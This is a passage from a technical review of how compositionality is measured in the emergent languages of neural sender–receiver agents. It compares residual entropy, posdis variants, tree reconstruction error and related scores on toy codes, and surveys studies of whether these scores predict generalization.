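Posdis starts from the positions, which is why it can miss an attribute that the protocol never expresses. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, started from the attributes instead. Their measure, residual entropy, works like this:

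1. Divide the message positions into groups, one group for each attribute.
2. For each attribute, calculate how much uncertainty remains after seeing only the symbols in its group, as a share of the uncertainty at the start.
3. Average over the attributes.
4. Repeat for every possible division and keep the lowest result.

As a formula,

residual entropy = min over divisions of (1/*N*) Σ H(*C*ᵢ | *z*ᵢ) / H(*C*ᵢ)

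where *N* is the number of attributes, *C*ᵢ is an attribute and *z*ᵢ is the part of the message in its group. A value of 0 means compositional and 1 means non-compositional, so the direction is the reverse of posdis.

Resnick and colleagues designed this measure for inputs with six attributes of ten values each, which their networks encoded in strings of 19 to 25 binary digits. Twenty digits are enough to give each of the million possible inputs its own string. Encoding each attribute in a separate group of digits takes four digits per attribute, or 24 in all, and the networks reached a perfect score only when the strings had at least that many. The researchers describe the measure as reliable in this particular environment, and they used no human data.

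ORDERED has a residual entropy of 0, REORDERED 0.25 and SCRAMBLED 0.5, which matches topsim's ranking and contradicts posdis's. The code that never encodes shape gets 0.5 instead of a perfect score. But the fully holistic code *aa*, *bb*, *xx*, *yy* gets a perfect 0. Each of its two letters identifies the whole object, so one position can be assigned to colour and the other to shape with no uncertainty left. Residual entropy does not penalise a position for also revealing the other attribute.

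Perkins found the same weakness on a larger scale. With 25 objects and messages of ten binary symbols, an exhaustive search gave a perfect score to all seven kinds of code tested, including one with a random message for each object. Long messages allow so many divisions that one of them will usually give a perfect score.

### The greedy variant

The search is also slow. Perkins's main experiments on networks used 20 positions and five attributes, which gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, ways to assign positions to attributes. Perkins therefore replaced the search with a greedy rule that assigns each position to the attribute it is most informative about. Perkins then subtracted the result from 1, so that a higher score means more compositional, and named the score "human compositional entropy".

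The shortcut can change the result a lot. In REORDERED, both letters are most informative about shape, so the greedy rule assigns both to shape and none to colour. This gives REORDERED a score of 0.5, the same as SCRAMBLED, whereas the full search would have given REORDERED 0.75. Perkins also compared the two methods on a code in which each symbol shifts the next one along the alphabet. The full search left a residual entropy of 0.08, nearly perfect, while the greedy rule left 0.39.

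The "human" in the name refers to Perkins's assumption about which codes people can use, and was not based on a test of people. Perkins assumed that people can use codes that put words side by side, even if the positions are then rearranged in the same way for every message. A code that scatters the letters of each word in one fixed pattern gets a perfect score, while a code that keeps words whole but changes their order gets about 0.6. But when Perkins taught people codes based on English abbreviations, they did far better with the code that kept words whole and changed their order.

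### One name, several formulas

Kaszyński credits posdis to Chaabouni and colleagues but divides by something else. In place of the position's entropy, the denominator is its information about the best-matched attribute, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

[I(best) − I(second)] / [I(best) + ε]

This version measures how selective a position is, regardless of how much it conveys. Suppose the first letter of a message gives the shape perfectly, and the second is *x* for 55% of red objects, 45% of blue ones, and half the objects of each shape. Anyone who guessed the colour from the second letter would be right 55% of the time. That letter has 1 bit of entropy and carries 0.007 bits of information about colour and none about shape. The original formula gives the letter a score of 0.007 and the protocol a posdis of 0.50, while Kaszyński's gives both a score of almost 1.

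If the second letter had no link with colour, as in SCRAMBLED, the new formula would give it 0 and the protocol 0.5. A useless letter can therefore get almost any score, depending on chance patterns in the sample. Such letters occurred in one of Kaszyński's experiments, where one of four senders saw only a frame from before the ball moved, and its messages carried practically no information about the ball.

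Kaszyński's change to the formula can be justified. If a version of ORDERED used *a* or *c* at random for red, the extra variation would carry no information about shape, and a reader would have only one more letter to learn. The original formula would lower the first position's score to 0.67, while Kaszyński's would leave it at 1. However, both scores have the same name, which makes them easy to confuse.

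The difference is moderate for protocols whose positions carry plenty of information. For the two trained protocols that Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed, Kaszyński's formula gives 0.79 instead of 0.70, and 0.11 instead of 0.05. The difference can still change how a protocol is classified. REORDERED rises from 0.33 to 0.5, which ties it with SCRAMBLED, and both then exceed 0.4, the threshold above which Kaszyński counts a protocol as compositional.

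Carmeli and colleagues keep entropy in the denominator of posdis, so their values are on a different scale from Kaszyński's, even though both papers date from 2026. The published formula for bosdis divides by the size of the vocabulary, but the value of 0.42 for Lang1 comes out only if one excludes the four symbols the language never uses. Including them gives 0.21.

One of Kaszyński's runs had a posdis of 0.993 but got only 33.7% of held-out cases right, compared with an average of 67.8% for runs of its kind. Kaszyński suggests that its messages had an orderly structure irrelevant to the task. Like topsim, posdis measures only the sender's side, so Kaszyński also tested directly whether a receiver used the positional structure in messages from a sender with a posdis of 0.753. The receiver had to judge whether one ball's elasticity exceeded another ball's friction. Blanking the position for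 either property reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while blanking a position the receiver did not need reduced it by less than 3.

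## Tree reconstruction error and tests on languages of known structure

Tree reconstruction error (TRE) measures compositionality more directly than topsim, which compares distances, or posdis and bosdis, which match single positions or symbols to attributes. To compute it, one builds an explicitly compositional copy of the protocol and measures how much it differs from the original. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) introduced TRE as a general measure for a network's outputs, whether messages or rows of numbers. A TRE of 0 means the copy is perfect, and lower values mean the protocol is more compositional.

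### Building the copy

The calculation needs a tree for each input, showing its basic concepts (primitives) and how they combine. For a red circle the tree is just ⟨red, circle⟩. A scene with two objects needs two levels, such as ⟨⟨red, circle⟩, ⟨blue, square⟩⟩. The rest goes like this:

1. Choose a composition function, which combines two pieces into one, and a distance between messages.
2. Give every primitive a piece of message, which can be arbitrary at first.
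3. Build a message for each input by combining the pieces as its tree directs.
4. Adjust the pieces until the built messages are as close as possible to the real ones. The average distance that remains is the TRE.

As a formula,

TRE = min (1/*n*) Σ δ(*m*ᵢ, *m̂*ᵢ)

where *m*ᵢ is the real message for input *i*, *m̂*ᵢ is the built one, δ is the distance, and the minimum is over all possible pieces. For a red circle, *m̂* = η(red) ∗ η(circle), where η gives the piece for a primitive and ∗ is the composition function.

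For messages made of symbols, Andreas wrote each symbol as a row of zeros with a single 1 and added up the absolute differences. A wrong letter then costs 2, because one 1 is missing and another is in the wrong place. A blank costs 1. The composition function was

η ∗ η′ = *A*η + *B*η′

where *A* and *B* are learned matrices that can move symbols between positions but cannot turn one symbol into another. With only four objects, this comes to the same thing as adding a piece for the colour to a piece for the shape.

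ORDERED (*ax, ay, bx, by*) has a TRE of 0. If red is *a* followed by a blank, blue is *b* followed by a blank, circle is a blank followed by *x*, and square is a blank followed by *y*, then adding the color and shape pieces gives every message exactly.

REORDERED (*ax, ya, bx, yb*) can't be copied this way, because the piece for red would have to put its *a* first for circles and second for squares. Pieces may contain fractions of letters, and the best available copy gives circles "half *a*, half *b*" followed by *x*, and squares *y* followed by "half *a*, half *b*". Each message is off by ½ + ½ = 1, so TRE is 1. For SCRAMBLED (*ax, by, ay, bx*), the best copy has the right first letter but "half *x*, half *y*" for the second, so TRE is also 1. The fully holistic code (*aa, bb, xx, yy*) has a TRE of 2, the worst possible score for two-letter messages, since leaving every piece blank would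 give the same score.

### What the evaluator has to supply

The evaluator has to provide the trees. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) criticizes reconstruction measures for taking the parts from outside the protocol and for making strong assumptions about how the parts combine. The choice of trees determines the score even for coloured shapes, where the trees seem obvious. Suppose the evaluator described the four objects by their shape and by a made-up attribute, "kind", which groups the red circle with the blue square and the other two objects together. SCRAMBLED's first letter gives the shape and its second letter gives the kind, so its TRE would fall from 1 to 0. The low score would be correct for those attributes, but few people would think of sorting the objects that way.

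Trees have to record more information when objects are related to each other. In Bailey and colleagues' example of a red ball on a brown table, the tree has to show that the ball is on the table and not the other way round.

The composition function matters just as much. Andreas proved that if every input has a different tree, some composition function always brings TRE to 0. That function can be a lookup table that returns *aa* when given the pieces for red and circle. Even a holistic code would then count as compositional, so the evaluator has to restrict the function in advance.

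Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) showed in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* that the problem occurs in practice. They calculated TRE with three composition functions: addition, a linear function like Andreas's, and a small neural network with 50 hidden units. Addition and the linear function gave similar results. The neural network was flexible enough to produce low errors even for random and holistic codes, but it failed on one of the rule-based codes.

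The choice of distance function can also change the result. Korbak and colleagues replaced Andreas's absolute differences with cross-entropy. Each primitive adds points to the letters in each position, and the points become probabilities. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right letter, so it is small whenever that letter has many more points than the others, whatever its exact total.

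This suits REORDERED. If, in the first position, square adds 20 points to *y*, red adds 10 to *a*, and blue adds 10 to *b*, then *y* wins for squares and the colour letter wins for circles. The table compares the lowest error each method can reach or approach on the small codes.

| Code | Adding pieces, absolute differences | Adding points, cross-entropy | Any function allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
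| ORDERED | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| REORDERED | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SCRAMBLED | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Fully holistic | 2 | 0 | 0 |

SCRAMBLED's 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, the error from guessing its second letter by coin toss. The fully holistic code passes the cross-entropy test because the world is small. If red and circle each add 10 points to *a*, and the other letters get points in the same way, *a* has 20 points for a red circle and no other letter has more than 10. In a large world, each letter is used for many unrelated objects, so adding points this way no longer works well.

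For someone reading messages, the 0 for REORDERED makes more sense than the 1. But a protocol's TRE depends on the trees, the function and the distance used, so a published value means little without them. Some inputs are also easier to break into parts than others, so *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides TRE by the value obtained with randomly assigned attributes to show how much the real attributes help.

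### The communication game

Andreas trained 100 sender–receiver pairs from different random starting points. The sender described two objects, each with two attributes, in a message of four symbols from a vocabulary of 16. The receiver tried to reconstruct both objects and got partial credit for partly correct answers. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training.

Protocols with lower TRE tended to lose less reward between familiar and new object pairs (*r* = 0.50), but they also tended to earn less reward overall (*r* = 0.57 between TRE and reward). Many protocols with a low TRE failed to communicate. A sender that always writes the same message has a perfectly compositional code by this measure, because one fixed message is easy to rebuild from parts. Both correlations remained, at 0.6 and 0.38 respectively, when Andreas looked only at agent pairs that earned more than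 half the maximum reward on new objects.

Andreas printed parts of two protocols with very different errors, 4.30 and 2.96, whose receivers did about equally well on new object pairs (rewards of 0.61 and 0.59). Blank pieces would give an error of about 4 on four-symbol messages, so the copy of the first protocol explains practically nothing. The second protocol scores better but would still frustrate a reader, because it uses *jbbb* for both a red square with a blue circle and a red square with a blue square.

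Andreas also proved a link with topsim. If the copy is within ε of every message, and the distance meets certain conditions, then the distance between two messages can exceed the distance between their trees by at most 2ε. Similar meanings must therefore get fairly similar messages. The result doesn't guarantee that different meanings get different messages, and a reader needs both properties.

In another experiment, networks learned visual concepts such as "digit 8 on a black background" from two example pictures. During training, TRE rose and then fell together with the amount of information the networks' internal representations kept about the pictures. Andreas considered this consistent with the idea that networks discover compositional representations as they discard irrelevant detail. The experiment involved no messages, so it has little bearing on whether people can read a protocol.

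### What people judged

The paper's section on human judgments uses an existing dataset in which people rated two-word English noun phrases from 0 to 5 according to how far the meaning of the phrase follows from its words. "Graduate student" got a high rating and "gravy train" a low one. Because the judgments were about English, the section doesn't test whether people can understand machine-invented protocols, though it could easily be mistaken for such a test.

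Andreas trained a standard word-embedding model on 250 million words of news text, which gave each word and each phrase a vector of 100 numbers. TRE then measured how far each phrase's vector was from the sum of two learned word vectors. The phrases with the lowest errors included "application form", "polo shirt" and "research project", and those with the highest included "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg".

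The rank correlation between TRE and the ratings was −0.34. As expected, phrases that people found more compositional tended to have lower errors, but the relation is weak. The raters never saw a vector, and nobody in the study learned, read or wrote a machine-invented code.

Even for English, a measure could correlate with the ratings partly because it picks up phrase frequency. Liu and Neubig (2022) point out in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* that more frequent phrases tend to get higher ratings in datasets of this kind, including the one Andreas used.

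Liu and Neubig built a new set that paired each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency. "Sail under false colors", for example, went with "distribute among poor parishioners". Three people rated 1,001 phrases from 1 to 3. The researchers then applied TRE to phrase vectors from four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2), using a weighted sum of the two parts plus a constant as the composition function. This function predicted the phrase vectors fairly well, but its errors mostly did not match the human ratings.

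A low TRE for a network's representation was a poor guide to whether people thought a phrase was built from its parts, even in a language the raters knew. This could be a fault in the models, as Liu and Neubig believe, because the models may not represent idioms as people understand them.

### Nine codes with known rules

Korbak and colleagues tested the scores on codes whose rules they had written. They distinguish trivial from non-trivial compositionality. In a trivially compositional code, the meaning of the whole is the overlap of the meanings of its parts, so "blue circle" means anything that is both blue and a circle. "Good cook" is non-trivial, because a good cook need not be a good person. Negation, word order and context also go beyond overlap.

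The test set had one trivially compositional code, six non-trivial ones, one holistic code and one random code. The inputs were 625 combinations of 25 colours and 25 shapes, except where a code's rule required a different set.

The researchers calculated seven measures and published the results as a chart, without the numbers. They also printed small samples of the codes, most with five colours and five shapes, which are enough to calculate the topsim, posdis and bosdis scores in the table. For the context-sensitive code, the calculation counts context as a third attribute and assumes five colours and five shapes with separate letters.

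| Code | Rule | "Blue circle" | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One letter per colour and one per shape | *hi* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negation | A circle is "not a box" | *a!x* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Order-sensitive | The same letters name colours in first place and shapes in second | *da* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Context-sensitive | The sender names the colour, the shape or both, as the situation requires | *e*, *h* or *eh* | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
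| Entangled | The letters give the difference and the sum of the colour's and shape's numbers | *jd* | −0.35 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rotated | The same, with the letters numbered differently | *ef* | −0.35 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Diagonal | One letter gives the sum, the other a position along it | *jj* | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The failures have different causes:

- Topsim goes wrong on the entangled code because changing one attribute changes both letters, while changing both attributes may change only one. Blue square is *ii* and green square is *dd*, but green circle is *if*. Objects with nothing in common can therefore have closer messages than objects of the same shape.
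- Posdis is 0 for the entangled, rotated and diagonal codes because each position is equally informative about colour and shape. In the context-sensitive code, the first letter may name either a colour or a shape.
- Bosdis ignores position, so the order-sensitive code scores 0, like the small code *aa, ab, ba, bb*.
- Context independence is high when each symbol goes reliably with one concept and each concept with one symbol. Negation lowers it because *x*, the word for a box, also appears in every message about a circle.
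- Conflict count is the number of times a symbol appears in a position without its usual meaning there. It requires as many symbols as attributes, so it is undefined for the negation and context-sensitive codes, whose messages vary in length.
- Generalization accuracy, which the researchers measured by training a new receiver on 80% of the inputs, was low for every non-trivial code except the order-sensitive one. They suggest that the receiver may not have been powerful enough.

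Only TRE with the linear function gave good scores to all six non-trivial codes and poor scores to the holistic and random codes. Bailey and colleagues write that a combination of topsim, posdis and bosdis could also identify the compositional codes. The table gives this little support because all three scores are low for the entangled, rotated and diagonal codes.

The cross-entropy distance explains much of TRE's success. For the entangled code, number the colours *c* and the shapes *s* from 0. The first letter has to stand for *c* − *s*. Give the letter that stands for *k* this many points:

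2*k*(*c* − *s*) − *k*²

The total is highest when *k* = *c* − *s*, so the correct letter is always chosen. It is also the sum of a part that depends on the colour, 2*kc* − *k*², and a part that depends on the shape, −2*ks*, which is all the linear function requires. Similar schemes reproduce every other code in the table.

With Andreas's absolute differences, the five-by-five entangled code would get a TRE of 2, which is the worst possible score and no better than a holistic code's. Korbak and colleagues are careful to credit the result to a "properly parametrised" TRE.

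Even their version has limits. The printed sample has enough letters for every sum to have its own. If there were only five letters and the sums wrapped around, like the hours on a clock, adding points would be no better than guessing. SCRAMBLED has the same problem, because its second letter is *x* when the colour and shape numbers add up to an even number and *y* otherwise.

Whether TRE classified the codes correctly also depends on what should count as compositional. Korbak and colleagues count any code whose messages follow from the concepts by a suitable rule, even if no single letter has a meaning. Bailey and colleagues call this definition unconventional. Perkins notes that Andreas's general definition, which places no limit on the rule, also covers holistic codes.

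Gilberti and colleagues built two similar codes. In one, overlapping characters combine by clock-style addition, as a loose model of vowel changes like *sing*, *sang*, *sung*. In the other, one unit rearranges the characters of another. These codes had lower topsim and bosdis than codes that put units side by side, and they were harder for networks to learn. Gilberti and colleagues call it a matter of interpretation whether the low scores are a fault in the measures. If the purpose is to find codes that people can read, a low score for such a code might be more useful than a high one.

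### Learning AND, OR and NOT

Like topsim and posdis, TRE measures only the sender's side. Mu and Goodman (2021) developed Approximate Compositional Reconstruction (ACRe), an extension of TRE that also involves the receiver, in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*.

Their senders described sets of objects instead of single ones. A set can illustrate "blue or rectangle", and it can also illustrate "red" without any particular shape, so the senders produced real messages for the primitives and these did not have to be inferred. For each primitive, a small language model learned to imitate the sender's messages. Other networks then each learned one operation, AND, OR or NOT. The AND network took a message for "red" and a message for "triangle" and learned to produce the sender's message for "red and triangle".

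The researchers kept 20% of the AND and OR combinations out of this training, built messages for them and gave the messages to the original receiver. The receiver judged which objects fitted each message, a task on which guessing is right 50% of the time. Testing on held-out combinations guards against the lookup-table problem, since a memorized list has no entry for a new combination.

| Messages given to the receiver | Both agents saw the same examples | Agents saw different examples |
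|---|---|---|
| The sender's own | 86% | 84% |
| Built by ACRe | 65% | 70% |
| The sender's message for the most similar other concept | 56% | 56% |

The built messages worked better than borrowed ones but clearly worse than the sender's own. Mu and Goodman can't tell whether the gap comes from their method or from a lack of compositional structure in the protocols.

Mu and Goodman also looked at the messages. In one protocol, the message for "yellow and triangle" combined symbols from the messages for "yellow" and "triangle", much as English would. The message for "green and triangle" used symbols from "green" but none from "triangle". ACRe approximated both messages better than the simpler methods did, although a person looking for the symbols for "triangle" would have found them only in the first. Mu and Goodman conclude that the learned operations are "not particularly interpretable".

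### Structure for a model and structure for a reader

To read *if* in the entangled code, a person first has to know that *i* stands for 0 and *f* for 2. The colour's number is half the sum of the two, (0 + 2)/2 = 1, and the shape's number is half their difference, (2 − 0)/2 = 1. In the sample's numbering, colour 1 is green and shape 1 is a circle. Someone who had been told the rule could do this with pencil and paper, but finding the rule from examples would be much harder, because colours and shapes have no inherent numbering.

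None of this affects TRE. The fitting procedure is given the trees in advance, can adjust hundreds of numbers at once and never has to put the rule into words. A low error therefore shows that a model of the chosen type can exploit regularities in the code, but not that a person would notice them. Korbak and colleagues tested no people. Perkins did, but the TRE values reported for those codes come from Andreas's version of the measure, so they don't show how well the version that passed the nine-code test would predict human performance.

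## Whether the scores predict generalization to new combinations

A compositional protocol should help its users handle held-out combinations, because they already know what each part of a new message contributes. Many researchers assume this link. Of the 35 studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 26 use generalization as a measure of compositionality, the same number that use topsim.

Chaabouni and colleagues measured compositionality scores and generalization to new combinations separately and found almost no correlation between them. Later studies that used other games and training methods have found correlations ranging from strongly positive to negative.

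### The experiment with 141 settings

The inputs in Chaabouni and colleagues' reconstruction game had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each, and the total number of inputs ranged from 25 to 10,000. In most settings the researchers trained ten pairs of networks from different random starting points and tested them on the held-out tenth of the inputs.

The analysis included only pairs of agents that got more than 99.9% of their training inputs right. Without that filter, pairs that never agreed on a code might have scored low and also generalized badly, which would have looked like a link between compositionality and generalization.

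Test accuracy rose with the number of possible inputs (rank correlation 0.86). The networks got no held-out inputs right when the two attributes had 10 values each, and nearly all of them right when each had 100.

To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the team drew 10,000 inputs from each of three worlds, with 100, 140 and 200 values per attribute. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 66.7% and then 22.8%, although the number of training examples stayed the same. Each value appeared in training with about 90 of its 100 possible partners in the first world, but with only about 45 of 200 in the last. Generalization therefore depends heavily on the training data. A score computed from the protocol can help explain only the remaining differences between pairs trained on similar data.

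Within each of the 141 settings, the researchers correlated each score with test accuracy. Only four settings had a significant correlation for any score. Topsim and posdis each correlated significantly in three of them, and bosdis in one.

They then looked closely at one setting, with two attributes of 100 values each and three-symbol messages. The first column of figures below comes from that setting, and the second pools protocols from all settings.

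| Score | Range among protocols with over 98% test accuracy | Share of protocols scoring above 0.5 that reached over 80% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Posdis | 0.02 to 0.72 | 90% |
| Bosdis | 0.03 to 0.40 | 50% |
| Topsim | 0.11 to 0.64 | 11% |

Chaabouni and colleagues found that protocols with hardly any measurable structure could generalize almost perfectly. In the setting they examined closely, no protocol combined a high score with low accuracy. They conclude that compositionality is not necessary for generalization, but that the positional kind is at least sufficient.

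The shares in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. Small worlds rarely produced good generalization, whatever the protocol was like. They were also the only worlds in which the senders could have very few possible messages, a condition that goes with high topsim. Many of the high-topsim protocols may therefore come from worlds too small for any pair to generalize. Chaabouni and colleagues also don't give the corresponding shares for protocols that score below 0.5, so we can't tell how much a high posdis raises the chance of good generalization. A high posdis doesn't guarantee it, since Kaszyński's run with an almost perfect posdis had poor accuracy on held-out cases.

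The protocol with a posdis of 0.70, in which two symbols carried most of the information and the first resolved ambiguities, illustrates how a code can generalize without being fully orderly. The attributes had 100 values, but the sender used only 96 different symbols in one of the two main positions and 98 in the other, so some symbols had to cover more than one value. The first symbol was a better clue to an attribute in exactly those messages where the main symbol for that attribute was a poor clue. With the first symbol and the main symbol both intact, the receiver got the attribute right every time. The researchers call this "leaky disentanglement" and compare it to ambiguous words in human languages, which people understand from context.

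### How much the null result rules out

With ten runs, a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.8 to be significant at the 1% level that Chaabouni and colleagues used. Chance alone would make each score significant in one or two of the 141 settings. If the true correlation were 0.3 in every setting, each score would be significant in roughly three to five of them, and if it were 0.5, in 12 or more. The actual counts for the three scores were three, three and one. This is evidence against a strong link within settings, but we can't tell from these counts whether there is a weak link or none.

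A weak link within settings can also be a strong link seen through a narrow window. If all the pairs in a setting generalize almost perfectly, or all of them fail, there is little variation in accuracy for a score to predict. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation over the full range, *u* is the share of the original spread that remains, and *r*′ is the correlation over the narrower range. If *r* is 0.8 and the spread of accuracy shrinks to a quarter of its original size, *r*′ is 0.32. That would fit the counts for topsim and posdis quite well.

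The individual counterexamples still hold. A protocol with a posdis of 0.05 and over 99% test accuracy proves that networks can generalize without the kind of order that posdis measures.

### Harder tests with known attributes

Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, reply to this work and to Kharitonov and Baroni's experiments with hand-written codes. They note that the usual test holds out a uniform random sample of objects. When that sample is small, as in the experiment above, the test is fairly easy. A blue circle may be held out, but the training set still contains about 90 other blue objects and 90 other circles.

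According to Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023), in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, the reply's position is that compositionality does predict generalization on a suitably large dataset. Bailey and colleagues describe the reply's result more cautiously, saying that in some settings compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for success on held-out combinations.

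Two studies that trained networks on less than 1% of a large set of possible objects found a strong link between the scores and generalization to new combinations. *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on 4,000 of the million possible objects with six attributes of ten values each. In the training set, each value appeared about 400 times and each pair of values about 40 times, but a particular combination of four values appeared less than once on average.

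Rita and colleagues suspected that the usual training method was hiding the link. They showed that the networks' training error splits into two parts:

error = H(*x* | *m*) + D(best reading of *m* ‖ receiver's reading of *m*)

The first part is the uncertainty remaining about object *x* after message *m*, even for an ideal reader. It is 0 if every message refers to only one object. The second part measures how far the receiver's interpretation is from the ideal reader's. During ordinary training, the first part soon fell to almost 0. The second part kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones, which means the two networks had adapted to each other in ways that worked only for familiar objects.

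To limit this, the researchers restricted the receiver's training. In one version, they restarted the receiver after every change to the sender and stopped training it once its performance on a separate set of objects stopped improving. In another, they gave it a fixed number of training steps each time. They also tried methods that needed less computation, such as penalizing large weights in the receiver. Accuracy in the table is the share of attributes that a freshly trained receiver got right on new objects.

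| How the receiver trained | Accuracy on new objects | Topsim |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously, as usual | 58% | 0.22 |
| With a penalty on large weights | 72% | 0.25 |
| With the penalty and without a normalization layer | 87% | 0.30 |
| Restarted, with early stopping | 95% | 0.39 |
| Restarted, with the best fixed number of steps | 95% | 0.42 |

Topsim and generalization rose together. Pairs trained in the usual way all clustered at the low end, and Rita and colleagues suggest that such a narrow range may explain the earlier null result.

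In the setting that Chaabouni and colleagues examined most closely, topsim ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 even among protocols with nearly perfect accuracy, a wider range than that of the averages in this table. So if a narrow range is the explanation, it must be the range of accuracy, not of topsim.

The table also compares different training methods. A method that stops networks from adapting too closely to each other could raise both topsim and generalization without either depending on the other. Someone choosing among protocols trained the same way needs to know whether topsim separates the good ones from the bad.

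Cheng and colleagues provide that comparison. They trained 30 pairs in the same way, in a world of the same size, and tested them on new combinations. On average, the pairs got 57% of new objects completely right, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The scores correlated with that accuracy as follows:

| Score | Rank correlation with generalization |
|---|---|
| Topsim | 0.81 |
| Bosdis | 0.74 |
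| Posdis | 0.29 |
| Context independence | 0.23 |

The paper's text gives a correlation of 0.83 between topsim and generalization. How well the pairs had trained explains only part of this. Accuracy on the training and validation data also predicted generalization, with a correlation of 0.75, but its correlation with topsim was only 0.57. Holding that accuracy constant lowers topsim's correlation with generalization only to about 0.7.

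Topsim predicted generalization well across the 30 protocols. Their topsim scores ranged only from 0.26 to 0.43, but their accuracy varied a lot. This fits the idea that a ceiling or floor on accuracy weakened the correlations in the earlier study, though the two experiments also differ in message length, number of attributes and amount of training data.

The choice of accuracy measure can also create a ceiling effect. When Cheng and colleagues scored single attributes instead of whole objects, the same pairs averaged 91% and the standard deviation fell to 4 points.

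The difference in the scores' ranking between the two studies is harder to explain. Posdis came closest to guaranteeing generalization in one study and predicted it poorly in the other. A researcher would have to test a score in their own game before using it to predict generalization.

### Games with pictures

The link Rita and colleagues found between topsim and generalization disappeared when they replaced attributes with photographs. The sender described one photograph, and the receiver had to pick it out of 1,000. They used photographs of faces from the CelebA collection and of many kinds of objects from ImageNet. Early stopping again improved generalization, especially with few training photographs, but topsim hardly changed.

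| Training photographs | Accuracy, usual training | Accuracy, early stopping | Topsim, usual training | Topsim, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,492 faces | 67% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 2,123 faces | 39% | 69% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 50,732 from ImageNet | 77% | 81% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 12,683 from ImageNet | 51% | 64% | 0.17 | 0.20 |

In the second row, accuracy rose by 30 points while topsim fell slightly. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues also worked with photographs in *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), and according to Bailey and colleagues, they too found that topsim predicted generalization poorly. They suggest that topsim may become less reliable as the agents describe more complex things.

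The problem could be how the photographs were compared. Both teams measured distances with a separately trained vision model, and Bailey and colleagues note that this model may not match what the agents themselves represent. Rita and colleagues also tried a distance based on CelebA's list of facial attributes. With that distance, topsim stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 for every training method. The faces may differ in ways the list does not cover, or the messages may lack the kind of structure topsim detects, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

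A lack of agreed attributes cannot fully explain the problem, because Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) found a similar one with computer-generated images whose attributes are known exactly. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* compared seven ways of training a sender and receiver to reconstruct images, with ten runs for each, and reserved some attribute combinations for testing.

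One method trains a new sender to get the old receiver to produce the same picture, without requiring it to copy the old sender's messages. Compared with the basic method, this raised topsim from 0.244 to 0.283 and cut the reconstruction error from 0.212 to 0.176 on images of simple shapes. On images of a robot arm, it raised topsim from 0.133 to 0.156, but the error also rose, from 0.015 to 0.020.

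Across all seven methods, the rank correlation between average topsim and average error is −0.16 for the shapes, which is close to no relation. For the robot arm it is 0.86, so the methods with higher topsim tended to produce worse pictures. Each correlation is based on only seven averages, and pixel error can be small even if the receiver gets a small object wrong. Still, a researcher who used topsim to choose a training method for the robot arm would not have picked the most accurate one.

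Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, tested whether protocols are useful outside the game by training a language model on messages about photographs and then on a small amount of text in a human language. For Hebrew, the benefit of training on the messages correlated at 0.74 with the agents' accuracy on new photographs and at only 0.003 with topsim.

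The best predictor, at 0.83, was a score for how well a network could translate the messages into English captions of the same photographs. No person read the messages, but the translation score at least tests whether a message can be translated into words that people understand.

### Synonyms, homonyms and free word order

Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, argue that protocols that generalize are compositional, but the usual scores fail to detect this because the protocols vary in ways that human languages also do. For example, in English "loves" and "adores" mean nearly the same thing and "bank" has several meanings, while Basque allows several word orders.

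The paper measures four kinds of variation, each on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). All four are calculated from a table of how often each letter appears in each message position for a given value, such as "Ollie" as the subject of a sentence.

- Synonymy is high if a value goes with many different letters even in its most predictable position. For each value, it is the entropy of the letters in that position, divided by the highest entropy possible.
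- Homonymy reverses the calculation and is high if a letter could stand for many different values.
- Word-order freedom is high if no position reliably carries a given attribute. To compute it, one averages the letter entropies over all the values of an attribute, position by position, and takes the lowest average.
- Entanglement is high if two attributes have similar averages in every position, which suggests that the message encodes them in the same places.

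We can use the small codes to check what these measures detect. The table omits homonymy because its value depends on how one treats letters that never appear in a position.

| Code | Synonymy | Word-order freedom | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORDERED (*ax, ay, bx, by*) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| REORDERED (*ax, ya, bx, yb*) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| SCRAMBLED (*ax, by, ay, bx*) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fully holistic (*aa, bb, xx, yy*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

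REORDERED has no synonyms, since *a* always means red, but the measure counts changes in word order as synonymy because it scores each position separately. All three measures also rate REORDERED as at least as variable as SCRAMBLED, although SCRAMBLED's second letter has no meaning of its own. The measures show how far a code departs from a fixed one-to-one pattern, but not whether the departure is the harmless kind found in human languages.

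In the experiment, networks used messages of up to six letters to describe simple sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood", with 25 possible subjects, verbs and objects. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, gives the results for three sizes of network. The harder test used combinations chosen to differ systematically from those in training. Each row averages 20 runs.

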